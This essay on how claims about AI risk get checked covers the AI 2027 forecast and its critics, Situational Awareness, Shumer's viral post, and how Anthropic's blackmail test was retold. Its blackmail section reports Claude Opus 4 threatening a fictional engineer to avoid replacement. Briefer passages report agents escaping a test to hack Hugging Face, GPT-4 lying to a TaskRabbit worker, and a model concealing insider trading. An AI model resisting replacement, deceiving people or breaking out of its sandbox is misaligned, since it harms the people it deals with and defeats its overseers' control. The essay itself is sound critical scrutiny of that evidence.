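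In *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education and Skills*, Mr Justice Burton compared Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarize climate research for governments. He found good support for the film's main claims that the climate is warming, mainly because of human emissions, and that the effects will be harmful if nobody acts. But he identified nine departures from mainstream science. For example, Gore suggested that melting ice could raise sea levels by up to 20 feet in the near future, whereas the consensus was that this would take millennia. Gore also blamed climate change for Hurricane Katrina, but the judge found too little evidence for that.

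Burton put "errors" in quotation marks because he was comparing the film with scientific opinion, not deciding the scientific questions himself. He also held that balance did not require equal time for each side. Schools could show the film as long as teachers had guidance notes explaining where Gore departed from mainstream scientific opinion.

A judge could check some of the claims in *The AI Doc* the same way. Lawyers could argue about which laws cover AI, and a water company could give evidence about its reservoirs. When Yudkowsky predicts the "abrupt extermination" of humanity, the judge could rule that he holds a minority view, but not that he is wrong, because there is no equivalent of the IPCC report to compare his prediction with. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs with the backing of about 30 countries, comes closest, but on loss of control it mostly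 records that experts disagree. The survey's 5% median wouldn't settle the matter either, because it summarizes guesses about an event with no precedent.

The guidance notes would be easier to copy. Burton's judgment led the government to issue them so that teachers would know which of Gore's claims to question. The discussion guide offered with *The AI Doc* comes from the Center for Humane Technology. The center's co-founder helped start the film project, and viewers can join the center's campaign on the same page as the guide. Someone with no part in the film could write a guide to which of its statements are documented, which are forecasts, and who paid the people who made those statements.

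## How self-published essays, newsletters and videos are checked

Nobody has to approve an essay on a personal website, a newsletter or a YouTube video before it is published, whereas a documentary usually has to satisfy a lawyer and an insurer. Audiences therefore depend on what the author discloses and on anyone who checks the work later. In the best-documented case, a volunteer found serious mistakes in the forecasting model behind the online scenario *AI 2027*, but only after about a million people had visited the page.

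### What can stand in for a reviewer

| Substitute | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Named authors | Missing expertise, financial interests, a poor record | Mistakes by well-qualified people |
| Linked sources | Misquotation and invented facts | Evidence the author left out |
| Published model and data | Wrong calculations and hidden assumptions | Anything nobody takes the time to rerun |
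| Open comments | Whatever readers happen to know | Assumptions that most of the readers share |
| Corrections | Errors that someone has already found | People who read the first version and never come back |
| Dated forecasts | Predictions that fail | Bad reasoning behind a lucky guess, and anything not yet due |

Authors can also ask people to comment on drafts. According to its team, *AI 2027* received comments from hundreds of people, including Yoshua Bengio, though some saw only parts of the text. Such readers may know as much as a journal's referees, but they can't stop publication.

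### AI 2027 and its readers

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who had tested persuasive essays on his blog's readers. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain builds an AI that takes over the company's programming in early 2027 and is far more capable than any human by the end of the year. The story has two endings. In one, the race between companies and countries continues and AI kills everyone. In the other, people slow down and at least a small group of them keeps control.

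In the launch post, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave readers some reasons to trust the team. They said Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting project and Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had "held up well". Those predictions were in a 2021 blog post about the following five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praised that post lavishly but listed some misses, such as American limits on chip exports to China, which the post predicted for mid-2024 but which came in late 2022. Alexander writes Astral Codex Ten, so this praise came from a co-author. Readers can still check the 2021 post's predictions for themselves.

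JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast. Vance's statement is firmer evidence than the story about Biden and *Mission: Impossible* because it comes from Vance himself, but it doesn't show that the paper changed his mind. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know and worried that China would carry on.

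Readers could easily mistake the scenario for what the authors expected. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that the team chose a detailed story to give readers more to examine, even though a vaguer one would be more likely to come true. In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, he called the scenario roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about a one in five chance of progress at least that fast.

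### How the timeline model worked

The authors backed the story with five research supplements and published their simulation code. One supplement forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding about 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person.

The simpler of its two methods uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The forecasters began with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. Each then picked the horizon at which a model would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years of work, and Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on this supplement, chose a month and a half. The forecast date depends mainly on how quickly the horizon doubles.

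With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the formula is:

horizon = 15 minutes × 2^(months ÷ 4.5)

The forecasters gave this curve a weight of about 40%, and about the same to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach the two thresholds, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

| Threshold | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
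|---|---|---|
| Month and a half of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

The full model then shortened these times, because AI would increasingly help with AI research, and added a few months for the coder to become cheap. The forecasters ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges they thought plausible, and got a spread of dates.

The forecasters preferred the second method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They estimated when AI would match the best humans on these tasks, then added time for skills the tasks don't cover, such as handling very large programs.

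### What titotal found

In June 2025, eleven weeks after *AI 2027* was launched, the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized its timeline modelling in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). He is a computational physicist who claims no special expertise in AI. He had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but responded because it kept spreading.

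His main objection was to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the doublings take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … months. The total never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, however many doublings there are. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most common arrival year for the superhuman coder in the simulation was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. This is because the 36 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes take only 44 months on this curve, compared with 13 and a half years at a constant rate.

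A curve can be useful for a while even if it eventually breaks, so titotal looked for reasons to choose this one. The forecasters had argued that a person who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month project, so later doublings should be easier. He replied that AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones. METR's 11 data points were too few to settle the question. He fitted two curves that matched them almost equally well, and by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon while the other reached a horizon of a few months.

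He also found that the write-up didn't match the code. For the preferred method, the write-up described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen. A graph on the website, which Alexander had shared as *AI 2027*'s prediction, did not come from the model. Its caption had each doubling getting 15% easier instead of 10%, and it gave one AI model twice its real horizon.

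Publishing code is supposed to expose mistakes like these, but someone still has to look closely. The blogger behind *The practical value of flawed models* had already experimented with the code and distrusted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero, yet missed most of what titotal found. Titotal also wrongly accused the model's authors of a falsehood, saying they had left one of the inputs out of the write-up. He then found it in a table and apologized in an edit.

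### The authors' reply

Lifland had checked titotal's draft for factual errors before it came out. In a reply for himself and Kokotajlo, he conceded that the graph was misleading, dropped one argument for the superexponential curve and awarded titotal $500. He had already revised the model, and its two versions now gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, but still a 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027. He said that someone who was sure the curve wasn't superexponential but accepted everything else should put that chance lower, though still above 10%.

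The two sides still disagreed about what a model is for. Titotal thinks people shouldn't base decisions on a model unless it fits past data well or has a strong theoretical justification. Lifland thinks forecasters have to include important factors even when no data exist, and that an imperfect public model is better than a private hunch because people can criticize it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, welcomed the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

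Lifland's defence of publishing works better for people who read the supplements than for the public. One commenter objected that if forecasters choose a sensitive function and then the inputs that feel right, they "might as well draw the graph by hand". Lifland admitted that readers could conclude the forecast was a simple extrapolation. He hesitated to add a prominent warning because people outside his community might then dismiss the forecast as useless, though he wondered whether this was motivated reasoning. An independent editor would probably have insisted on the warning.

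### Grading the predictions for 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised that figure to nearer 75%.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
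| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Forecasters who grade their own predictions have to make judgment calls, even when they report the outcomes honestly. The February post included a score of 75%, the plain average for the 15 individual predictions. Seven of those were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead, which lowered their score and deserves some credit. But a grade can also depend on which forecast the result is compared with. METR's measured horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph that titotal had criticized. The same result therefore counts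 as on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which line a reader had seen.

In an outside assessment, the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the most important prediction was how much AI speeds up AI research, which the authors themselves had graded at only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the figure was misleading because it was measured from a mistaken starting estimate. To illustrate this kind of error with invented numbers, suppose the authors believed that AI made research 1.3 times as fast in early 2025 and predicted 1.6 a year later, but the true figures were 1.1 and 1.35. Measured from the mistaken estimate, the speed rose by 0.05 instead of 0.3, or 17% of the prediction. Measured from the true starting point, it rose by 0.25, or 83%.

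Second Thoughts' author corrected the article and regretted not contacting the team first. But the low grade still reflects an error by the forecasters, who had overestimated how useful AI already was when they wrote. AI Futures Project explained to a reader that METR's trial showing that AI tools slowed programmers down had not come out by then.

*AI 2027* predicted too high a score on SWE-bench, and so did forecasters in a separate survey. The surveyed forecasters expected the best score at the end of 2025 to be 88%, and it was 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, while Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted revenue more accurately. Anyone can rescore Lifland and Kokotajlo's predictions, since the spreadsheet is public, but no outsider seems to have published a complete regrading.

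Even if every prediction *AI 2027* made for 2025 had come true, that would be little evidence for the frightening part of its scenario. A reader of Second Thoughts pointed out that the scenario combines two stories, one of fairly steady progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap, and that success on the first doesn't imply the second. A commenter on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can grade a claim that a model shares its makers' aims until something goes wrong. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' blog, judged the whole scenario unlikely but its basic elements individually plausible, which is consistent with the grades so far.

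The authors later changed their forecasts. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. A sceptic who expected nothing especially scary by the end of 2027 published counter-predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, reasoning that claiming later to have been right wouldn't count unless the predictions were already on record.

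### Claims from Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him from its safety research team. He argued that computing power and better algorithms were each improving AI by about half an order of magnitude a year, or about tenfold a year combined. If this continued, he thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He said this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

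| Claim | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue reaches $10 billion a year if the trend holds | Late 2024 or early 2025 | A few months late: OpenAI announced it in June 2025 |
| A data centre for training AI uses about 1 gigawatt | About 2026 | Roughly right: Meta and OpenAI were building sites of this size in 2025 |
| A company such as Google or Microsoft earns $100 billion a year from AI | Mid-2026 | Probably too early |
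| AI outpaces many college graduates | 2025 or 2026 | No agreed test |
| AI can do an AI researcher's work | 2027 | Not yet due |
| The US government starts its own project to build such AI | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |

Aschenbrenner's $100 billion claim is hard to score exactly because Google and Microsoft don't report all their AI revenue separately. Second Thoughts put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $60 billion in the spring of 2026. Aschenbrenner offered the claim as a naive extrapolation rather than a firm prediction, and revenue fell short of it by less than many readers expected in 2024.

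The claims about money and electricity are much easier to score than the one about graduates, because AI's abilities are uneven. An AI may write a better essay than most graduates but fail to arrange a meeting. *2025 in AI predictions* notes the same difficulty with Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which it rates mostly false. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks forecasters for precise definitions and for earlier predictions that can be checked before the main one. Aschenbrenner gave such earlier predictions more often than he gave precise definitions.

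He disclosed on the essay's website that he had founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI. The firm gives him a reason to forecast well, because he loses money if he is wrong, but also a reason to convince other people, because their enthusiasm raises the price of his investments.

### Matt Shumer's warning

*Something Big Is Happening* (Shumer, 2026), published on 9 February, compared the state of AI to February 2020, when few people realized what Covid was about to do. It told readers that AI would soon disrupt most work done on a computer, and urged them to start using AI seriously and get their finances in order. The roughly 5,000-word essay had more than 20 million views on X within a day, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, and The Free Press' *Are we at an AI precipice* later put the total above 80 million. X counts a view when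 a post appears on someone's screen, so these figures don't show how many people read the essay. At 33 million views, the post had 53,000 likes, about one for every 620 views.

Shumer runs OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant, and he disclosed early in the essay that he builds and invests in AI. In Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?*, one critic called the essay "AI-generated word salad" from someone with a vested interest. Zero Shot Press' *Something Big Is Happening* reports that Shumer acknowledged Anthropic's Claude had helped him write the essay, but this help matters less than whether he checked what Claude wrote.

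The most specific rebuttal came from Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. Shumer cited METR's finding that AI could do longer and longer tasks, but left out that its headline figure requires success only half the time and mostly concerns programming. At that rate, a job made of three such tasks in a row would succeed one time in eight, if each succeeded or failed independently. Titotal estimated that the tasks AI can do with 50% success are about four times as long as those it can do with 80% success, so five hours at 50% would become about 75 minutes at 80%. Marcus also complained that Shumer gave no data for his claim that new systems usually write complex software perfectly, and recalled that others couldn't reproduce the results Shumer had once claimed for his own model.

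Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, checked Shumer's essay claim by claim and concluded that almost nothing in it was a lie, but that Shumer had left out the context. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, objected to the essay's central analogy with Covid and argued that economic data pointed to a different conclusion.

Other critics thought Shumer was too gloomy, rather than too impressed by AI. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI could do complex work at record speed but called his tone irresponsible, arguing that fear pressures legislators to restrict a tool that helps ordinary people. Their examples, including a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness, show that AI can be useful, which Shumer hadn't denied, but they don't rule out AI replacing many workers.

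*Fortune* republished Shumer's essay two days after it appeared and ran Chilson and Frazier's reply nine days after that, both as commentary. *Fortune*'s editors could have refused the essay, but tens of millions of people had already seen the post on X by the time they republished it.

### Publishing on forums

Researchers who worry about AI often post their work on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or the Alignment Forum before or instead of sending it to a journal. Readers vote posts up or down and argue in the comments. Titotal's critique appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and had 286 points on the latter, so these readers reward criticism of work that many of them like.

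Critics of the practice worry that readers who share an assumption won't notice it. *Against credulous AI hype*, posted on the same forum, complains that people there treat AI companies' announcements as fact when they should read them as advertising aimed at customers and investors. Votes can make this worse, because readers may upvote a post for agreeing with them as well as for being right. Forum readers also choose what to examine. Titotal spent his spare time on *AI 2027* because it was famous, and he might never have examined a little-known post with the same errors.

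One defence of self-publishing is its speed. METR released its time-horizon study in March 2025 and *AI 2027* used it within weeks, whereas a journal might have taken a year to publish either. The exchange between titotal and Lifland is also public, so an outsider can see which objections Lifland accepted and which he rejected, whereas referees' reports are often secret. Peer review is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees in 2021, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them.

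Still, a referee would probably have asked how much the forecast changed when each input changed. This routine question exposes the 15-nanosecond problem. The hundreds of people who read drafts either didn't ask it or didn't get the curve changed. Forums are good at starting arguments about a work, but nobody on them is responsible for getting basic questions answered.

Motives also differ. Under titotal's post, one commenter called the forecast's marketing somewhat misleading but said it had made "good propaganda if nothing else". Another replied that nobody should mislead people for a good cause. In the discussion of *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, someone who had helped shape *AI 2027* said its makers had tried to make it persuasive only if its claims were true. The published code supports his account, since propagandists don't usually help people find their mistakes,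 but the missing warning about hand-picked inputs counts against it.

### Who pays the creators

Donors pay for many videos about the dangers of AI. Abramovitch found public grants of about $3.2 million to Rational Animations, most of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The channel then told him it had received about $4.4 million in total, so an outsider searching grant lists would have missed over a quarter of the money. Mox, which runs a workspace in San Francisco, advertised a paid three-month fellowship for twenty creators of AI safety content and promoted it with an estimate of how many minutes of viewing each donated dollar buys.

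Manifund, which published Abramovitch's analysis, disclosed at the top that it has funded such videos. Some of the checking an editor would do then took place in the open comments. The podcaster who had corrected the figures for his own clips also pointed out that Abramovitch had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, when the podcast had about a million and most of the rest belonged to other videos on its channel. He added that some podcasts inflate their figures with paid advertising. He gave as one sign a video with 20,000 views and only 50 likes, a ratio he considered at least twenty times too low for an ordinary audience. He had warned Abramovitch about missing data before publication and offered to help, but Abramovitch published the analysis anyway.

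Money also comes from the other side of the debate. Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, on which Kokotajlo and Alexander launched *AI 2027*, has carried advertisements for Google's AI video generator. Patel names his sponsors, and listeners can hear where an advertisement starts. The funding of policy groups is harder to trace. *Fortune* told readers that Chilson and Frazier work with the Abundance Institute, which favours rapid adoption of new technology, but not who funds it. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. American law requires the committee to name its donors, but generally doesn't require the same of its sister organization Build American AI, a nonprofit that runs advertising campaigns.

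American disclosure rules cover product endorsements better than paid opinions. The Federal Trade Commission expects anyone paid to recommend a product to say so clearly, and YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotions. Those rules mostly don't apply when a foundation pays for a video about AI and extinction, because the foundation isn't selling anything, so the creator often doesn't have to tell viewers about the payment. In 2023 the Federal Election Commission declined to require online influencers to disclose that a campaign had paid them for a post.

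## How one laboratory result changed as it was retold

In May 2025 Anthropic published a test in which its new model, Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Less than a year later the story appeared in the film *The AI Doc*, and a newsletter about it said that the machine "did not want to die". The result is genuine, but each retelling included less about how Anthropic had obtained it.

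### What Anthropic did

The test comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, a 120-page safety report that Anthropic released with the model. Researchers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. Some emails implied that the company would soon take it offline and replace it with a new AI system, and others implied that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

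Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. To elicit blackmail, the researchers designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared Opus 4's values, Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier models also chose blackmail, but less often.

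Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", which may seem to contradict the 84%. But 84% is the rate once somebody has built the scenario, and the number of real cases also depends on how often such a situation comes up:

expected cases = tasks × share of tasks like the scenario × rate in the scenario

Suppose a model carries out 100 million tasks a year and one in a million resembles the test. At the test's blackmail rate of about 84%, those 100 tasks would produce about 84 attempts at blackmail. If only one task in 100 million resembled the test, there would be about one attempt. The test estimated how often the model attempts blackmail in such tasks, but it did not measure how common those tasks are.

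Anthropic also reported that the model nearly always described its harmful actions openly and did not seem prone to such actions in ordinary use. It concluded that its concerns about the model did not amount to a major new risk. Readers may want an independent assessment of that conclusion because Anthropic sells the model, although they know about the blackmail only because the company published it.

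A month later Anthropic released a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested models from several companies and found blackmail rates of up to 96%. Fortune (2025) covered the follow-up and called the original test "highly engineered". In the follow-up, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model resorted to blackmail only because it thought it was being tested. However, the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so some other difference between the runs may explain the gap.

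### What the news reports kept

The BBC headline *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* reads like a general rule about AI. The article was much more careful, and kept the fictional company, the instruction about long-term consequences, the lack of other options, the preference for ethical pleas and Anthropic's conclusion about the risk. But it left out the 84% figure, so readers couldn't tell whether "often" meant one run in three or nine in ten. It also added an X post by Aengus Lynch, who describes himself as a safety researcher at Anthropic. Lynch wrote that blackmail occurs in all leading models, whatever their goals.

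Other reports left out different details. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down* (Nolan, 2025) mentioned the fictional test in a summary under the headline but not in the headline. *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (Axios, 2025) mentioned the fictional emails but reported that the model attempted blackmail "on multiple occasions", which would also be true if it had done so in two runs out of a hundred.

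Headlines like these may also lead companies to disclose less, if publishing a disturbing test brings worse press than publishing nothing. Fortune noted that Google and OpenAI had faced criticism for late or missing model cards.

### What the film and the newsletter kept

In *The AI Doc*, the director Daniel Roher discusses the test with Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Techdirt quotes Roher asking, "And nobody taught it to do that?" and Ladish replying, "No, it learned to do that on its own." The reviewer, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, argues that this is misleading because the researchers put strong pressure on the model and went through hundreds of prompts before they got the result.

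Ladish's answer is defensible if Roher meant to ask whether Anthropic had trained the model to blackmail people. Anthropic's researchers later investigated whether their training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, and concluded that this was not the main cause. But many viewers would think Roher was asking whether anyone had pushed the model into blackmail, and the researchers had. If he had asked what else the model could have done, viewers might have learned that it had only one alternative.

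Weiss-Blatt's correction is also selective. She writes that the researchers made sure blackmail would be the default, but leaves out that the model still resorted to blackmail when its replacement shared its values. Someone who read only her review might wrongly conclude that the researchers had told the model to commit blackmail.

The Associated Press story carried by WTOP described the film as including stories about AI "blackmailing its programmers". The laboratory result involved a single fictional engineer, but this wording refers to several programmers who appear to be real.

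Adam Coleman gave a longer version in his self-published newsletter, gcoleman86. He wrote that a model, told it would be shut down and replaced, had blackmailed the engineer responsible, and that "the machine did not want to die". He called this a documented internal test result and said it was not science fiction, but he didn't mention that the engineer and the affair were invented. His source list includes publicity and news about the film, two reviews of it, and *AI 2027*, but nothing by Anthropic, which ran the test.

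The table compares the four accounts. The column for the film covers only the exchange that Weiss-Blatt quotes.

| Detail | System card | BBC report | Film exchange | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional company | Yes | Yes, but not in the headline | No | No |
| Instruction about long-term consequences | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Only two options | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rate | 84% in one version | "Often" | None | None |
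| Explanation | Goals related to "self-preservation" | "Self-preservation", in quotation marks | It learned "on its own" | It "did not want to die" |

### Where the motive came from

Coleman's phrase "did not want to die" is a more emotional version of what Anthropic had already written about self-preservation and the model's preference for its "continued existence". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains why this language comes so easily. Until recently only people produced fluent, relevant sentences, so readers infer a mind behind any text that resembles human writing. The researchers call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. They note that experts do it too and that decades of science fiction have reinforced it.

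The Institute for Law & AI defends describing the models in terms of intentions. It argues that the threat of replacement is the best way to make sense of what they did, without claiming that they have "true" intentions. In one run of the follow-up, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote, in reasoning it had been told was private, that it faced an imminent threat to its existence and that its best move was to use what it knew about an employee called Kyle. Models also blackmailed more often when the new system had different values, which fits this reading because someone protecting their values would behave that way.

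The result fits a less alarming reading equally well: the model may have been playing a role. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to an actor. Convincingly playing a gangster who breaks a rival's kneecaps doesn't reveal what the actor wants or will do after the show. A model that was continuing a thriller would also write a more desperate scene if the rival machine had hostile values. The model's written reasoning can't show which reading is right, because it may only partly reflect the process that produces the answer.

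The Next Web (2026) argues that the model's motive doesn't matter to Kyle, who receives the same letter either way. That is right about the harm, but the motive still matters to anyone trying to predict what the model will do in a different situation, or to change it.

### How much the test can show

Summerfield and his colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute want better tests because they think AI may pose existential risks. They think research on whether AI systems scheme against people is repeating the mistakes of 1960s and 1970s research on whether apes could learn language. Those earlier researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then Herb Terrace recorded and counted every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realizing it, and that one of Nim's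 "sentences," which was 16 signs long, was just repeated begging for an orange.

They similarly complain that AI research relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and uses words such as "pretend" and "willing" too loosely. They add that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model.

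The criticism that the evidence is anecdotal is the weakest of these against the blackmail test, because Anthropic counted how often the behaviour occurred. The lack of controls is a bigger problem. Anthropic varied the values of the replacement system, but the 84% rate alone doesn't show which part of the setup mattered. Suppose the rate fell only to 80% without the instruction about long-term consequences, but fell to 2% when a third option was available. The lack of alternatives would then explain nearly all of the blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then informed that another was better, might also waver between them, though nobody would see that as a threat to humanity.

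Some researchers reply that a demonstration only has to show that a behaviour can occur. An earlier paper, in which a model made an insider trade and hid it from its manager, called its single example an "existence proof" and drew no conclusions about how likely such behaviour was in practice. Fortune similarly argued that the blackmail test was contrived but showed that the model could reason unethically when it had no ethical option. One case is enough to refute the claim that a safety-trained model would never attempt blackmail, but it can't support the general claim that AI systems blackmail people who try to switch them off, which is how the BBC's headline reads.

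Summerfield and colleagues answer that even a demonstration has to be repeatable. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or may have misjudged it, and only a pattern of calls can show which. The blackmail test meets this standard, since a rate of 84% is clearly a pattern. But they also argue that a model capable of harm is less dangerous if it doesn't tend to cause harm unprompted, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. This is less reassuring if the person giving the instructions is careless or malicious.

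The public also sees a biased selection of tests. Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026), a sceptical response to a reported case of an AI mistreating someone, argues that safety researchers need evidence of danger to keep their funding and attract attention. It says that a finding that advanced AI models are just large computing systems that people build and manage would not make the front page of the *Wall Street Journal*. Nobody can therefore judge from the famous cases how common behaviour like blackmail is, though this selection doesn't make the blackmail result wrong.

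### What changed in 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic published its own explanation, *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in the model's safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, so it had not prepared the model for situations where it could use tools to act for itself. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act, an expectation it had probably learned from science fiction.

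Two results support this explanation. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. And training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and invented stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate in experiments from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This doesn't prove that frightening stories caused the behaviour, since the training could have reduced it whatever the cause. If the explanation is right, though, killer-robot fiction has noticeably affected how AI models behave, even though its effect on human audiences is hard to detect.

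Newer models do much better. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test, according to The Next Web. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Opus 4.5's zero is more informative because Anthropic didn't train it on those scenarios. However, newer models may have read about the test, and zero in 300 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues say the score doesn't guarantee safety in other situations.

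When *The AI Doc* opened in March 2026, the blackmail result no longer described Anthropic's latest models. It was still fair evidence that a company can release a model with a serious flaw in its training. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. The attack weakens the objection that AI systems do harm only in fictional companies, because the victim was real. It doesn't confirm the newsletter's version of the blackmail test, since it involved another company's models and a break-in rather than a threat made to avoid replacement.

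### Questions for the next story

Summerfield and colleagues describe an older story that changed in a similar way. In the usual version, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs off websites.

A reader of such a story can ask who and what was real, and who thought of each step. In the TaskRabbit story, the lie was GPT-4's, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. A reader can also ask what else the model could have done, and how many times it did this out of how many attempts. The usual version of the TaskRabbit story leaves out both. If a story gives the model a motive, it matters whether the researchers tested for it or someone added it later. It also matters whether the original is available and describes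 a model that people still use. The prompts and transcript of the TaskRabbit exchange are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher hinted that GPT-4 should lie. For the blackmail test, Anthropic answered most of these questions in three paragraphs of its system card.

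## How experts and institutions decide which sources to trust

Most people can't check claims about AI risk for themselves, so they have to decide whose word to take. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered an especially hard case, in which two apparent experts contradict each other. He argued that a layperson can sometimes choose sensibly between them without learning the subject. Suppose your eyes are shut while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. If you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold, you have good reason to stop believing him, even though you know no more about the cars.

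Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson might have about rival experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their past record. All five are harder to use for AI risk than for most subjects, because experts disagree and many have something to gain.

### Arguments and agreement

Goldman distinguished esoteric statements, which only specialists can assess, from exoteric ones, which a layperson can check. Karen Hao's claim about water was exoteric, because anyone could check it by dividing the data centre's planned supply by the number of residents. Whether training can give an AI system aims of its own is an esoteric question, and even specialists disagree about it.

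A listener who can't assess an expert's claims can still watch how experts argue with each other. If one expert answers every point her opponent raises and he can't answer hers, she probably knows more. Goldman warned that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because debaters and coached witnesses can learn to give them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, was more pessimistic, expecting a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

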